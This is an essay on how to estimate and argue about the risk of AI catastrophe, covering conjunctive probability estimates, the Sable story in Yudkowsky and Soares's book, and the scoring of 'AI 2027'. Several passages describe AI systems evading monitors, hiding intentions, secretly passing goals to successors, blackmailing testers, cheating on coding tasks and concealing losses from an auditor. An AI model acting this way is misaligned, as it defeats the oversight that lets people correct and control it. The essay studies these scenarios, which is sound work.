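The next table shows how much the 2.6% depends on the individual numbers. The changes are illustrative, except for the 33%, which comes from Harms's five requirements.

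| Changes to the chance that each safeguard works | Result |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Never building it: 20% instead of 10% | 2.3% |
| Shutdown: 33% instead of 60% | 4.3% |
| Better methods: 40% instead of 70% | 5.2% |
| Better methods 40%, shutdown 33% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary training 50%, better methods 40%, shutdown 33% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary training 85%, better methods 85% | 0.6% |

The highest result is more than 20 times the lowest, although none of these numbers would seem strange in a conversation about AI. The estimate is most sensitive to the safeguards that Bentham's Bulldog trusts most. Raising the chance that ordinary training works from 70% to 85% cuts its chance of failing from 30% to 15%, which halves the final estimate. Raising the chance that superintelligence is never built from 10% to 20% lowers the estimate by only about 11%, because that safeguard's chance of failing falls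 from 90% to 80%.

### Four ways to survive

Three philosophers, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, organise the whole question around how humanity might survive. They describe four "survival stories":

- Technical plateau: the science proves too hard, and AI never becomes extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
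- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals prevent it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. The estimate covers the next few thousand years, and "destroyed" includes a future in which people are alive but can no longer make meaningful choices. As in the other two estimates, each probability is conditional on the earlier stories having failed.

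If each of the four stories has a 90% chance of coming true, the chance of destruction, which requires all four to fail, is 0.01%. It is 6.25% if each story has a 50% chance, and 66% if each has a 10% chance. The pessimist gives each story a 90% chance of failing, nine times the optimist's 10%, so his estimate of the chance of destruction is 9⁴, or 6,561, times as high.

Cappelen and colleagues hope that this approach will shift the burden of proof. Sceptics usually attack stories about how AI could destroy humanity, which are easy to dismiss as speculation. Under this approach, they have to explain how humanity will survive, and their explanations may be just as speculative. A lasting ban, for instance, would need every country to agree to it and keep to it, even though each could gain by breaking it.

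That is a useful challenge, but their argument that the risk is at least 5% is weaker. They assume that the two plateaus together have at most an 80% chance of saving humanity. To keep the risk below 5%, an optimist must then see at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight will save humanity if the plateaus don't. They call this quite a strong attitude, but giving each of the two a 50% chance is already enough to reach 75%.

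The threshold also depends on the length of the list. Cappelen and colleagues mention adding a category for other ways to survive. If somebody who gave each of the four stories 50% also gave this category 50%, her estimate would fall from 6.25% to 3.1%. They are right that this wouldn't justify an estimate as low as 0.01%, but it would be below their 5%. They want readers to take the danger seriously, yet each survival story added to the list lowers their estimate of it.

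### Listing what has to go right

In all three estimates, a catastrophe requires several things to go wrong together. Carlsmith also wrote a version in which humanity is safe if any one of his premises is false, and it gave about a 95% chance of safety. He wanted to correct for readers who might think it more respectable to doubt any claim than to accept it. But as Soares pointed out, this version can't be used to check whether splitting the argument into six steps made the risk look too low. Every number in it is 100% minus the original number, so the result had to match the original 5%.

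Soares wanted a list of things that all have to go right. For example, he supposed that humanity will survive to 2070 only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, alignment is fairly easy, and researchers are competent and take alignment seriously. Someone who wanted to seem uncertain might give these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which multiply to a 22.5% chance of survival.

Carlsmith found the example helpful but doubted that humanity needs all three conditions to survive. It might manage with less than 20 years to prepare, or researchers who weren't very competent might solve an easy version of the problem. The same objection applies to estimates of doom that include unnecessary steps.

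Still, we can lay out either outcome as a series of necessary steps. In a made-up set of 1,000 equally likely futures, only three companies could cause an AI catastrophe, and a catastrophe happens in 200 of the futures. The left half of the table counts the futures remaining after each step towards catastrophe, and the right half does the same for safety.

| Step towards catastrophe | Futures left | Step towards safety | Futures left |
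|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody builds a dangerous AI | 800 | Company A causes no catastrophe | 900 |
| It escapes human control | 400 | Company B causes none | 840 |
| Nobody stops it | 200 | Company C causes none | 800 |

Catastrophe has a probability of 80% × 50% × 50%, or 20%. Safety has a probability of about 90% × 93% × 95%, or 80%. The two outcomes cover the same set of possible futures, so their probabilities must add up to 100%.

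Step-by-step estimates may not hold up when a forecaster has only her own judgment to rely on. She might reach a 20% risk of catastrophe by the steps on the left, then give each of the three companies an 80% chance of causing no catastrophe, which still sounds fairly optimistic. That makes the chance of safety only 51%, so her probabilities of catastrophe and safety add up to 71% instead of 100%. At least one of her six numbers must be wrong, and she should work out which before she reports the risk as either 20% or 49%.

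The steps on the right may also remind her of something she would otherwise neglect. Lifland, who also reviewed Carlsmith's report, complained that its premises encourage readers to imagine a particular AI going wrong, even though humanity's safety depends on no developer ever releasing a dangerous one.

### Estimates made both ways

Few people have published both a six-step estimate and a separate one. The table shows four cases, all based on Carlsmith's premises. The superforecasters reviewed his report in 2023, and their numbers are group medians.

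| Forecaster | Six premises multiplied | Separate estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | 5.1% | 4.6% (three premises) |
| Soares | 69% | 77% (three premises) |
| Kokotajlo | 44% | 65% (overall) |
| Superforecasters | 0.2% | 1% (overall) |

Everyone got a lower answer from the six premises except Carlsmith, who had made his two versions match. Soares predicted this, but the evidence is thin. He expected his own six-premise answer to be lower before he worked it out, which may have influenced the numbers he chose. Kokotajlo's 65% may include catastrophes that don't fit all six premises. Multiplying the superforecasters' medians may not give any one forecaster's answer, because the middle forecaster on one premise may not be the middle forecaster on the next.

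The gaps are also small compared with the differences between people. Soares's two answers are 8 points apart, but his lower one is more than 13 times Carlsmith's. The format may have reduced some of these estimates, but it can't explain why one person estimates 69% and a group of experienced forecasters 0.2%.

The superforecasters were less sceptical than Carlsmith about whether anyone will build dangerous AI. They gave higher probabilities than he did to such systems becoming possible (80%), to strong incentives to build them (90%) and to safe systems being much harder to build (58%). But they gave only 25% to a trillion dollars of damage, compared with his 65%, and only 5% to humanity then permanently losing power, compared with his 40%. They gave a 40% chance that such a loss would be an existential catastrophe, a judgement that depends partly on what makes a future good. Their low overall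 estimate therefore comes mostly from confidence that people will keep an AI's failures from escalating.

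## What happens when sceptics demand a concrete mechanism?

Anyone who shares the superforecasters' doubt that an AI could take power permanently will ask how it would do so. A sceptic makes a mechanism demand when he asks for a concrete account of how AI would cause a catastrophe before he will take the risk seriously. The request is reasonable, but the person he asks may have no answer that helps her.

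A sceptic asks the forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance how it would happen. She replies that a system much smarter than people would find a way. He objects that this is vague and that no evidence could count against it. She then tells him her six-detail story, including the rented servers and the engineered virus. He correctly points out that its probability is only 0.16%, and adds that the virus would be much harder to make than she thinks and that the whole thing sounds like science fiction. She answers that the AI could use some other weapon. He repeats his complaint that nothing could prove her wrong, this time because she changes the story whenever somebody finds a fault in it.

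His first objection is fair, because "it would find a way" gives him nothing to check. He would be wrong to treat 0.16% as the probability of catastrophe. His last complaint is harder to judge, since changing the weapon could be a sensible correction or an evasion, depending on whether she had good reasons to expect a catastrophe before she thought of the virus.

### Marcus's two complaints

Marcus makes both objections in his essay on "AI 2027". He calls the story "a house of improbable longshots" because too many things have to happen on time. He also says the team give no causal mechanism by which somebody might build an unstoppable AI within three years.

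The second complaint concerns the story's five AI systems, Agent-1 to Agent-5. Each is more impressive than the last, but Marcus finds no real account of how anyone builds them. Agent-2, for example, improves by training on synthetic data that its own copies produce. Marcus accepts that synthetic data has helped AI with mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, but he argues that nobody knows how to produce reliable synthetic data about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would unfold. He compares the ideas behind Agent-3 to the "positronic brain" in *Star Trek*, and notes that the story moves on to the president's briefings where a reader might expect an explanation of Agent-3.

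The two complaints are compatible, since a story can have too much detail about presidents and too little about machines. But answering the second complaint would strengthen the first. If the team had specified exactly how Agent-2 learns, they would have added another claim that could be false, giving Marcus another low probability to multiply.

The team also couldn't have supplied everything Marcus found missing. Anyone who could fully explain how to build Agent-5 would already have done most of the work of inventing it. Marcus can still reasonably ask for evidence that somebody will find a method. His point about synthetic data is useful because the story needs techniques that work where answers are easy to check to also work where they aren't, and researchers can test that on existing systems. METR's finding that AI models were poor at designing new tests for AI systems gives Marcus some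 support, although AI has sped up research anyway.

### Why listeners want detail

Tversky and Kahneman offer an explanation of why a listener might prefer the more detailed of two statements. They extend Grice's rules of conversation to a speaker who is unsure of the truth. She can guarantee that she is right only by saying something empty, such as "Inflation will continue so long as prices rise". To be useful, she has to risk being wrong. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that she may follow a "maxim of value" and choose the message with the highest expected value:

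expected value = information value if true × probability of being true

For example, a person who sees something moving in the dark may do best to call it a dog. "Animal" is more likely to be right but less informative, and "beagle" is probably wrong.

The table applies the maxim to the forecaster's messages. The probability in the second row and all the information values are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

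| Message | Information value | Probability | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 1 | 10% | 0.10 |
| An AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe | 4 | 5% | 0.20 |
| The full story with six details | 20 | 0.16% | 0.03 |

With these numbers the middle message is the best, like "dog". The sceptic is right to want more than the first message, but he would learn less, on average, from the full story than from the middle message. How much detail is worth having depends on what he wants to do with it. A government deciding whether to regulate rented computing power needs to know whether an AI is likely to use it, but doesn't need to know the workplace of the first person to notice the AI.

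Tversky and Kahneman point out that the answer to one question can influence the answer to a similar one, so a claim's usefulness can also distort judgments of its probability. A believer who finds a detailed story more useful may start to think it is more probable, while a sceptic can treat a vague claim as improbable because it is useless to him.

### The story of Sable

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Scott Alexander summarises the plot in *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The company runs Sable on all its chips at once to solve hard mathematical problems. Sable finds a way to think about escaping that its monitors don't recognise, and passes its wish to escape to the weaker version that the company sells. Copies of that version steal the program, rent computers and recruit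 human helpers. Sable later spreads a virus that causes cancer. People give it more and more computing power in the hope of a cure, and they die once it can manage without them.

Yudkowsky and Soares write in *Resources for Part II*, on their book's website, that their story "isn't a prediction". They accept that a series of choices can each seem plausible and still produce a very unlikely path. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, on the same site, they explain that the story illustrates how the arguments in the first part of the book fit together, and that imagining one particular path makes the danger feel more real to some people. They want their case to depend on the arguments rather than the story's details.

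They distinguish hard calls, such as predicting which path the future will take, from easy calls, which can include predicting where it will end if almost every path leads to the same place. They would have liked to tell ten stories, or a hundred, but had no room, so they suggest some other ways their story could have begun. Researchers might discover how to make AI learn throughout its life, or progress might stall for years until someone finds a better algorithm. Or AI might spread gradually through the economy without any breakthrough until, one ordinary day, the AIs are able to push people aside.

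Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they made the story easier to believe. They set it in the near future so that they would have fewer technologies to invent, and they expect the real future to be much stranger. Someone in 1925 would have found a true description of modern life hard to accept. They call their story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". Because they wrote it to be believable, readers shouldn't treat its plausibility as evidence that anything like it will happen.

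One story can answer somebody who thinks AI couldn't possibly kill everyone, by describing a way that isn't obviously impossible. But it can't show that almost every path ends with everyone dead, just as finding one road from London to Oxford doesn't show that most roads out of London go there. Ten stories wouldn't be much better if the same two people chose them all and relied on the same assumptions each time.

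### What reviewers made of it

Several reviewers disliked the book's storytelling. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* describes the middle section as near-future science fiction and the book's argument as urgent but poorly developed. Collier, in *More Was Possible*, complains of examples that don't quite make sense and premises that Yudkowsky and Soares don't fully explain. Bentham's Bulldog thought the pair used parables in place of arguments. Harms replied that they give simple arguments, then spend many more words on intuitions because those help newcomers most. Zvi, in *Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Anyone Dies*, quotes a more favourable response from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who thinks that exploring such possibilities helps bring out critical risks.

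Alexander found the book impressive but disliked Sable, which he thought sounded like "unnecessarily dramatic sci-fi". He complained that each new twist gives readers another chance to decide that the story is crazy. He wasn't a neutral judge, since he had helped to write "AI 2027" and thought it was better at making superintelligence seem normal.

Alexander suspects that some of the drama is there to answer critics from around 2005, who said that nobody would be stupid enough to give a dangerous AI access to the internet or to a factory. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore got used to explaining how an AI could escape through ingenious hacking. Companies now connect AI to the internet without hesitation. If Alexander is right, old demands for a mechanism helped produce the plot twists that newer readers find unbelievable.

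Alexander's main objection is to the technique that lets Sable become much smarter when it runs on more chips. He thinks the story relies on it too heavily, though he doesn't find it especially implausible. Many people who worry about AI expect competing systems to improve gradually over several years, which would give people time to catch early failures. In the story, the technique instead produces one AI that suddenly becomes dangerous. Alexander argues that if Yudkowsky and Soares think such a jump is likely, they should defend that view, because it is their main disagreement with everyone else. Otherwise, he argues, they have biased the story towards their own conclusion.

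This objection to the sudden jump matters more than a complaint about the cancer virus would. Another weapon could replace the virus without changing much else, but without the jump, people in the story would get more warning. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradual progress would end just as badly, and the opening with the ordinary Tuesday is meant to illustrate that. But the story of Sable gives readers no reason to agree, because progress in it is sudden.

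AI in Context changed or dropped several plot points when it made a 40-minute video based on the Sable story. It explains in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that it mostly did so to simplify the plot or bring Sable closer to current AI systems. The video could tell the story without those plot points, but that doesn't show whether a real catastrophe could happen without them, because a scriptwriter can choose how the story ends.

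### Predicting the winner but not the moves

In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares defend their confidence about the ending by comparing AI to Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. They couldn't predict its moves in a game, since that would require them to play as well as it does, but they could easily predict that it would win. They expect that as AI gets smarter, its actions will likewise become harder to predict, while it will become easier to predict that it will get what it wants. On this view, a sceptic who demands a mechanism is like a spectator who won't believe that Stockfish will win until an amateur tells him the winning moves.

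Yudkowsky made a similar argument in an older essay, *Belief in Intelligence*, using the examples of the chess champion Garry Kasparov and a friend who drives Yudkowsky to the airport through an unfamiliar city. Yudkowsky can't predict a single turn, but he can predict that they will arrive. He points out that this prediction has content because they might not arrive, just as Kasparov might lose.

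Yudkowsky's prediction that his friend will get him to the airport in time depends on knowing that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan the journey and knows the city well enough. He and Soares think that nobody can predict what an advanced AI will want, so for AI they need a different premise, that an AI with almost any goal would do better if it controlled the world's resources and people couldn't interfere. That may be true, but the chess program Stockfish is no evidence for it, because its programmers built it to win.

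Sceptics also object that chess has a long record and AI catastrophe has none. A chess rating is based on the results of many games, and anyone can check whether higher-rated players usually win. Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* similarly contrasts estimates of AI doom with the work of John Graunt, a London merchant. In 1662, Graunt used parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city would die before the age of six. Others could repeat his sums from the same records without knowing what any particular child would die of.

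So a forecaster can rely on either a good record of similar cases or a good understanding of the mechanism. Before the first Moon landing, engineers had no such record but understood the mechanism well. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has no record either, so sceptics can fairly expect her to say more about the mechanism. This is the best reason for their demand, and it holds despite the chess comparison.

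Chess also starts with equal sides. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against Stockfish 14 after removing some of its pieces. With equal pieces, titotal's rating implied about a one in 1.3 million chance of winning.

| Missing from Stockfish's side | titotal's results |
|---|---|
| A queen | 9 wins in 10 games |
| Two bishops | Won about half |
| A rook | 1 win in about 50 games |
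| A knight | Lost every game |

An amateur chess player with an extra queen can usually beat an engine that no human could beat on equal terms. If people discovered a hostile AI early, they might have a much larger advantage, including control of its electricity and the buildings that house its computers. The prediction that the smarter side will win therefore depends on what each side starts with.

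The experiment doesn't show how large an advantage people would need. As titotal accepts, the real world has secrets, betrayals and new inventions, all of which favour the smarter side. An advantage also helps only those who know how to use it. When titotal was a child, titotal's father, a strong chess player, often won their games even without a queen. One commenter replied that a hostile AI wouldn't reveal itself while it was weak. That is a good objection, but it depends on the AI hiding successfully. This makes it partly a claim about the mechanism, so a sceptic can ask for evidence that the AI could hide.

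An amateur who knows the rules of chess can list every legal move, even if he can't pick the best one. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that people may similarly be able to foresee an AI's options where they understand the physics well. If so, a sceptic can reasonably ask what kinds of action would be open to an AI, even though nobody can tell him which it would choose.

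### The nanotechnology dispute

Before Sable, Yudkowsky often illustrated the danger with advanced nanotechnology (machines built on the scale of molecules). Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once claimed nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010", but adds that an overconfident person with a history of predicting doom can still be right. Yudkowsky later used nanotechnology as an example of how a superintelligence could kill everyone without first needing an army of robots.

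In 2023, titotal criticised this example on chemical grounds. Researchers had modelled parts of such machines on computers but had made little progress in building them. Because computer models of molecules are approximate, even a very intelligent designer would probably need a lot of slow laboratory work. In titotal's view, an AI was unlikely to develop this technology quickly and in secret.

A defender can reply that living cells are already tiny machines that copy themselves, so physics must allow something of the kind. That answers the claim that nanotechnology is impossible, but titotal mainly objected that it would be hard and slow to develop. A defender can also say that nanotechnology was only an example, and that a superintelligence would find something better. The forecaster did this when she changed the weapon in her story, and the sceptic accused her of evasion.

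By the end of the story, Sable has either nanotechnology or enough automated factories and robots to do without people, whichever comes first. Proving that the nanotechnology won't work therefore rules out only one of two possible endings.

But factories are large, take a long time to build and need human workers at first, so an AI that has to rely on them must keep people's cooperation for longer. That gives people more chances to notice what it is doing and stop it. The superforecasters and Carlsmith disagreed most about whether people would manage that, so losing a fast, secret route should lower the estimate, even though another route remains.

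A failed example can also be evidence about examples nobody has tried. Suppose a reader thinks a hostile superintelligence is equally likely to have many workable routes to catastrophe or hardly any. He expects 80% of the routes people suggest to survive expert criticism if there are many workable routes, and 20% if there are hardly any. The middle column of the table shows how his confidence in "many routes" should fall as suggestions fail one after another. In the last column, he thinks people are worse at finding workable routes, so he expects only 40% of suggestions to survive even if there are many. All the figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the suggestions fail for unrelated reasons.

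| Suggestions that have failed | "Many routes", if workable ones are easy to find | "Many routes", if they are hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 20% | 43% |
| 2 | 6% | 36% |
| 3 | 2% | 30% |

The chess comparison is a reason to prefer the last column. If people can't foresee what a superintelligence would do, their failed guesses reveal little about it, and their successful guesses reveal less than they otherwise would. One suggestion that survives criticism raises the reader's confidence from 50% to 80% in the middle column, but only to 67% in the last. Someone who offers Sable as a reason to worry can't also dismiss every fault in it as irrelevant.

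A far-fetched example can also make the whole category seem less likely for no good reason, as with the horses in the question about Sarah's pets. Listeners may dismiss a forecaster who starts with nanotechnology, even if they would have taken a more ordinary route to catastrophe seriously.

### A claim that survives every failure

Barnett and colleagues object less to the details of Sable's plot than to Yudkowsky and Soares's theory of AI, which they think makes no clear predictions about what happens before the catastrophe. Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee today's language models, or how easily companies would get such capable systems to behave in a friendly way, yet they say their theory is compatible with all of this. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about weaker systems, not for an example of a murderous superintelligence, which would be unreasonable.

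Some sceptics compare the argument to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. He might be generous or planning to poison everyone, and either would explain the cookies. Without specific evidence of a plot, nobody should believe in one. Similarly, they argue, the mere possibility that an AI's friendliness hides murderous goals is no reason to think it does. The comparison is a little too kind to AI, since people know a great deal about what coworkers usually want and have much less experience with AI.

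On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares do cite evidence from existing systems, such as AIs blackmailing people in tests and cheating on programming tasks, and say this is what one would expect if AI has "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail and cheating are very human. These incidents won't settle the matter, because both sides can easily explain them afterwards. For a fair test, the two sides would have to agree in advance on a situation in which they predict different behaviour, such as one where an AI has an opportunity that no human has ever had.

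Some disagreements may not allow such a test until it is too late. Two people could expect the same behaviour from AI until it is strong enough to win, and disagree only about what it will do then. Neither the optimist nor the pessimist could test their claim before that point, and neither could justify being nearly certain. This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain, but much less of one for a forecaster who gives catastrophe a 10% chance.

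Barnett and colleagues doubt that the change from weak to unstoppable will be so sudden. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar stage. If they are right, people will be able to see whether companies catch and fix the failures of fairly powerful systems. Both sides could say now how many serious failures they expect, and how many of those they expect people to contain.

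Alexander accuses some sceptics of rejecting any warning about AI catastrophe that lacks a precise mathematical model, while worrying that AI will entrench bias or damage social trust even though they have no model of either. This is a fair objection to demanding a precise model, but it doesn't show that warnings of catastrophe deserve as much confidence as worries about bias, because people have already seen computer systems make biased decisions.

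### What would count as an answer?

Refuting a detail refutes the argument only if no reasonable replacement for that detail would lead to the same outcome. Sceptics can check this by removing the detail and asking what else could have the same effect. If nothing could, the argument is flawed as well as the story. If a replacement exists but is slower, less reliable or easier to notice, they should lower their estimate of the outcome's probability accordingly.

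Critics can also challenge a premise directly instead of the story. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) takes this approach to Yudkowsky and Soares's book as a whole. The Changing Lanes newsletter's *Book Review: If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that they never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. If that premise is false, giving Sable, the AI in the book's story, a different weapon won't repair the argument.

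Evidence can also support a premise without adding anything to a story. When Changing Lanes republished the review, it reported an experiment by Anthropic in which AI models graded transcripts. The models gave positive judgments about 74% of the time when they read that a negative judgment would lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when they read that a positive judgment would. Their judgments apparently depended on the consequences as well as the work. This behaviour is very different from wanting power, and the models may only have been imitating human sympathy. But it is relevant to whether AI acts as if it wants things, which the reviewer acknowledged might be starting to happen.

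The forecaster could therefore answer the sceptic without her six-detail story. She could say that an AI might get computing power by buying or stealing it, as criminals already do, and get help from people by paying or deceiving them. She could also say that it would have a reason to hide its intentions until people could no longer stop it. She could add that she is least sure whether it could stay hidden, and that she would lower her 10% estimate if AIs kept failing to deceive their monitors in realistic tests as they became more capable.

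This answer is short, but the sceptic can check it. He might accept the first two steps but argue that so much activity would be impossible to hide, and they could then look for evidence about that. If he instead doubts that an AI could do without human workers, she needs to answer that separately, because she hasn't addressed it yet.

The sceptic should also say which step he doubts and what evidence would change his mind, preferably before he hears the answer. If he will accept only a story that is both fully detailed and likely, the conjunction rule makes his demand practically impossible to meet, however dangerous AI may be.

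## How should a detailed scenario be written, read and scored?

The forecaster who gives an AI catastrophe a 10% chance can answer a sceptic without her six-detail story. The story will almost certainly not happen as told, but it may still have been worth writing. Tversky and Kahneman accept the use of scenarios to stimulate the imagination, establish feasibility and set bounds on probability, and a story can do these things without coming true.

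### What one story can establish

Calling an outcome feasible means only that it could happen, which is a much weaker claim than calling it likely. In Tversky and Kahneman's courtroom example, a defence lawyer may convince a jury that there is reasonable doubt by telling a plausible story of how somebody else might have killed the victim, without showing that this person even probably did it. The prosecutor has to show what actually happened, so a plausible story isn't enough.

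A story about AI can likewise answer someone who thinks a catastrophe is impossible, but only if every step in it could happen. A good writer can make an impossible step sound plausible, so readers need chemists to check the chemistry and security engineers to check the hacking.

The probability of any one story is a lower bound on the probability of its outcome, and the probability of a step that every route to that outcome requires is an upper bound. If a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that anyone ever builds an AI that can manage without human workers, and that a takeover is impossible without one, he can't consistently put the chance of a takeover above 30%.

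Writing a story can also show its authors which assumptions they are relying on. The AI Futures Project compares "AI 2027" to the American military's practice of gaming out a war over Taiwan, and says that describing the whole scenario makes the team notice questions and connections they had missed. In his interview with AXRP, Lifland gives the example of an AI with hostile goals, which many people had imagined would try to escape from the company that built it. When the team asked what it would do next, escape looked like a poor plan. Most of the world's AI chips belong to the leading companies, so an escaped AI would soon fall behind the AIs still inside them, and it might be caught. An AI that stayed could influence the company's decisions, and later the government's. In the story, Agent-4 therefore stays and secretly passes its own goals on to the next model.

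That plot rests on two assumptions a reader can examine: chips are scarce outside the big companies, and an AI can pass its goals to its successor. Lifland says that if the second were false, escape might be the AI's best chance. The plot also gives safety researchers a reason to look for sabotage of their own research as well as stolen files.

Scenarios are still not a good way to estimate probabilities, and Tversky and Kahneman warn that they often provide "illusory insight". They quote Pooh-Bah, an official in the comic opera *The Mikado*, who describes an execution that never took place and then says that his extra details give "artistic verisimilitude to an otherwise bald and unconvincing narrative".

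### Taking out the incidental details

An essential detail is one without which the outcome would not follow. An incidental detail is one that the author could change while the outcome stayed the same. To tell them apart, a reader can change one detail at a time and ask whether the ending still makes sense. Here is a short invented story to try this on:

In March 2031, a Dutch shipping company lets an AI run its warehouses. Training has taught the AI to seek high customer ratings, even where that hurts the company. It hides the resulting losses from the auditor, another copy of the same AI. Soon most of Europe's ports use the AI and dismiss the people who used to do the work. On a rainy Thursday an accountant in Rotterdam discovers the losses, but nobody can switch the AI off without stopping food deliveries.

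| Detail | Possible change | Does the ending still follow? |
|---|---|---|
| March 2031 | 2036 | Yes |
| A Dutch shipping company | A Korean electricity company | Yes, if people depend on what it supplies |
| The AI seeks high ratings | It seeks low costs at any price | Yes |
| The auditor is a copy of the AI | Independent auditors catch the first losses | No |
| Most ports use it | One warehouse uses it | No |
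| The ports dismiss their workers | They keep enough staff to run without it | No |
| A rainy Thursday in Rotterdam | Any other day or place | Yes |

What remains is an AI that pursues something its owners don't want, checks that fail to catch it, and essential services that can no longer run without it. Suppose this shorter version has a 2% chance of coming true. If it does, there may be a 1 in 10 chance that it starts in 2031, a 1 in 50 chance that a Dutch shipping company comes first, and a 1 in 4 chance that the AI is after ratings. Treating those three as independent, the story with all of them has a probability of

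2% / (10 × 50 × 4) = 0.001%

before anyone mentions the rain. A critic who proves that no Dutch shipping company would buy such a system has refuted the story, but has lowered the 2% only to 1.96%. A critic who proves that ports will always keep enough staff to run without AI has removed every version of the story that involves ports, and has given a reason to doubt the versions with power stations too.

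Whether a detail is essential depends on the claim being made. The year is essential to the claim that a catastrophe will happen by 2032, but not to the claim that it will happen one day.

*Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* sorts objections in much this way, into "core disagreements" and "minor details". One core disagreement is over when most of the humans at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully to its research. The scenario says June 2027, while the critic finds the scene fairly plausible but would place it decades later. The minor details include the White House setting up a committee within a month, which seems too fast to the critic, and the AI's use of biological weapons. The critic points out that the AI could instead have destroyed the nuclear submarines, persuaded people to leave the most valuable land, and ignored them from then on.

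The weapon does seem incidental, and Lifland agrees that it hardly matters once everyone defers to hostile AIs. But the critic's alternative leaves people alive. The killing is incidental to a forecast that humanity permanently loses control. A forecast that everyone dies depends on it, which makes that forecast a good deal less probable. Lifland thinks a misaligned AI in control would be less than 50% likely to kill everyone, partly because keeping people alive would take so few of its resources.

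### What the writers believed

Readers can't tell from the text alone which details the authors thought were likely. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what they considered most likely on the most important matters, such as the timing, whether AI would be misaligned and how involved the government would be. They then had to fill in many specifics they knew were improbable.

| Part of "AI 2027" | How Lifland describes it |
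|---|---|
| AI automates its own research in 2027 | Close to the team's most likely year |
| The AI is misaligned | The team's typical view before they started |
| What exactly the AI wants | Perhaps 10% or 20% likely |
| The safety techniques OpenBrain tries | Plausible examples, with no confidence in any of them |
| OpenBrain's clear lead over its rivals | Reasonable when the team began, doubtful by publication |
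| Two years between superintelligence and the takeover | No strong view |

When the team began in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed this would continue. The race looked closer by the time they published, but they kept OpenBrain's lead because changing it would have affected the whole plot. Long stories take a lot of work to revise, so some of their details will reflect what the writers believed a year or more earlier.

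A table like this one could have appeared beside the story from the start. The team published separate forecasts on several of these questions, including a list of goals an AI might have, but readers had to leave the story to find them. Authors could mark each important claim in the margin as their best guess, as one example among many, or as something they no longer believe but didn't have time to change.

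### A realistic story needs surprises

Choosing the most likely event at every step has another drawback besides leaving out delays. Lifland's example is a 3% chance each month that something "super crazy" happens. A writer who always picks the likelier option will write a month without a surprise, then another, and will never include one. "AI 2027" covers about five years, or 60 months. If the months are independent, the chance that all of them pass without a surprise is

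0.97⁶⁰ ≈ 16%

so the chance of at least one surprise is 84%, and the average number is 1.8. A five-year story with none is unrealistic.

Yet adding a surprise makes the story less probable. The version with one surprise in, say, May 2028 and none in any other month has a probability of 0.5%, compared with 16% for the version with no surprises. Describing the surprise, as a story has to, lowers the probability further. The most probable single story is therefore the one with no surprises, even though at least one surprise will probably happen.

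A writer who wants a typical story can draw a number from 1 to 100 for each month and write in a surprise whenever she draws 1, 2 or 3. Lifland thinks his team probably should have sampled more strange events, though he recognizes that each one gives critics something very unlikely to point at. Several short stories with different draws would show more clearly than one long story that the events are only examples. A reader who finds a bizarre event should ask whether the ending depends on it or whether the author included it because something bizarre will probably happen.

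### Scoring "AI 2027"

Any scenario as long as "AI 2027" will be false if read literally, so scoring it that way doesn't distinguish a good forecast from a bad one. "AI 2027" was false in this sense almost at once. No company is called OpenBrain, and by mid-2025 the best AI had scored 74.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, while "AI 2027" predicted 85%.

The same problem affects one-sentence forecasts. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions, forecast that opposition to data centres would become a campaign issue and affect the 2026 election results. The first part came true, but the published grade was "partial" because of the second. Of the 69 predictions graded so far, 33 were hits, 13 partial and 23 misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if partial hits get half credit. The forecasters would probably have scored better if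 they had listed the two claims about data centres separately, and readers would have learned more.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their predictions for 2025 by pace. A score of 100% means a measure moved as fast as in the story, and 50% means half as fast. The table gives some of the comparisons.

| Measure | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
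| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company reaches a value of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over the nearest rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall quantitative progress at about 65% of the story's pace, though the figure depends on the averaging method. Counting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, while averaging by category gives between 58% and 66%. Equal counting gives higher figures because seven of the predictions were about computing power, which had mostly kept pace. They sensibly preferred the lower figures, which make their forecast look less accurate, because they consider computing power a less important sign of progress than what AI can do.

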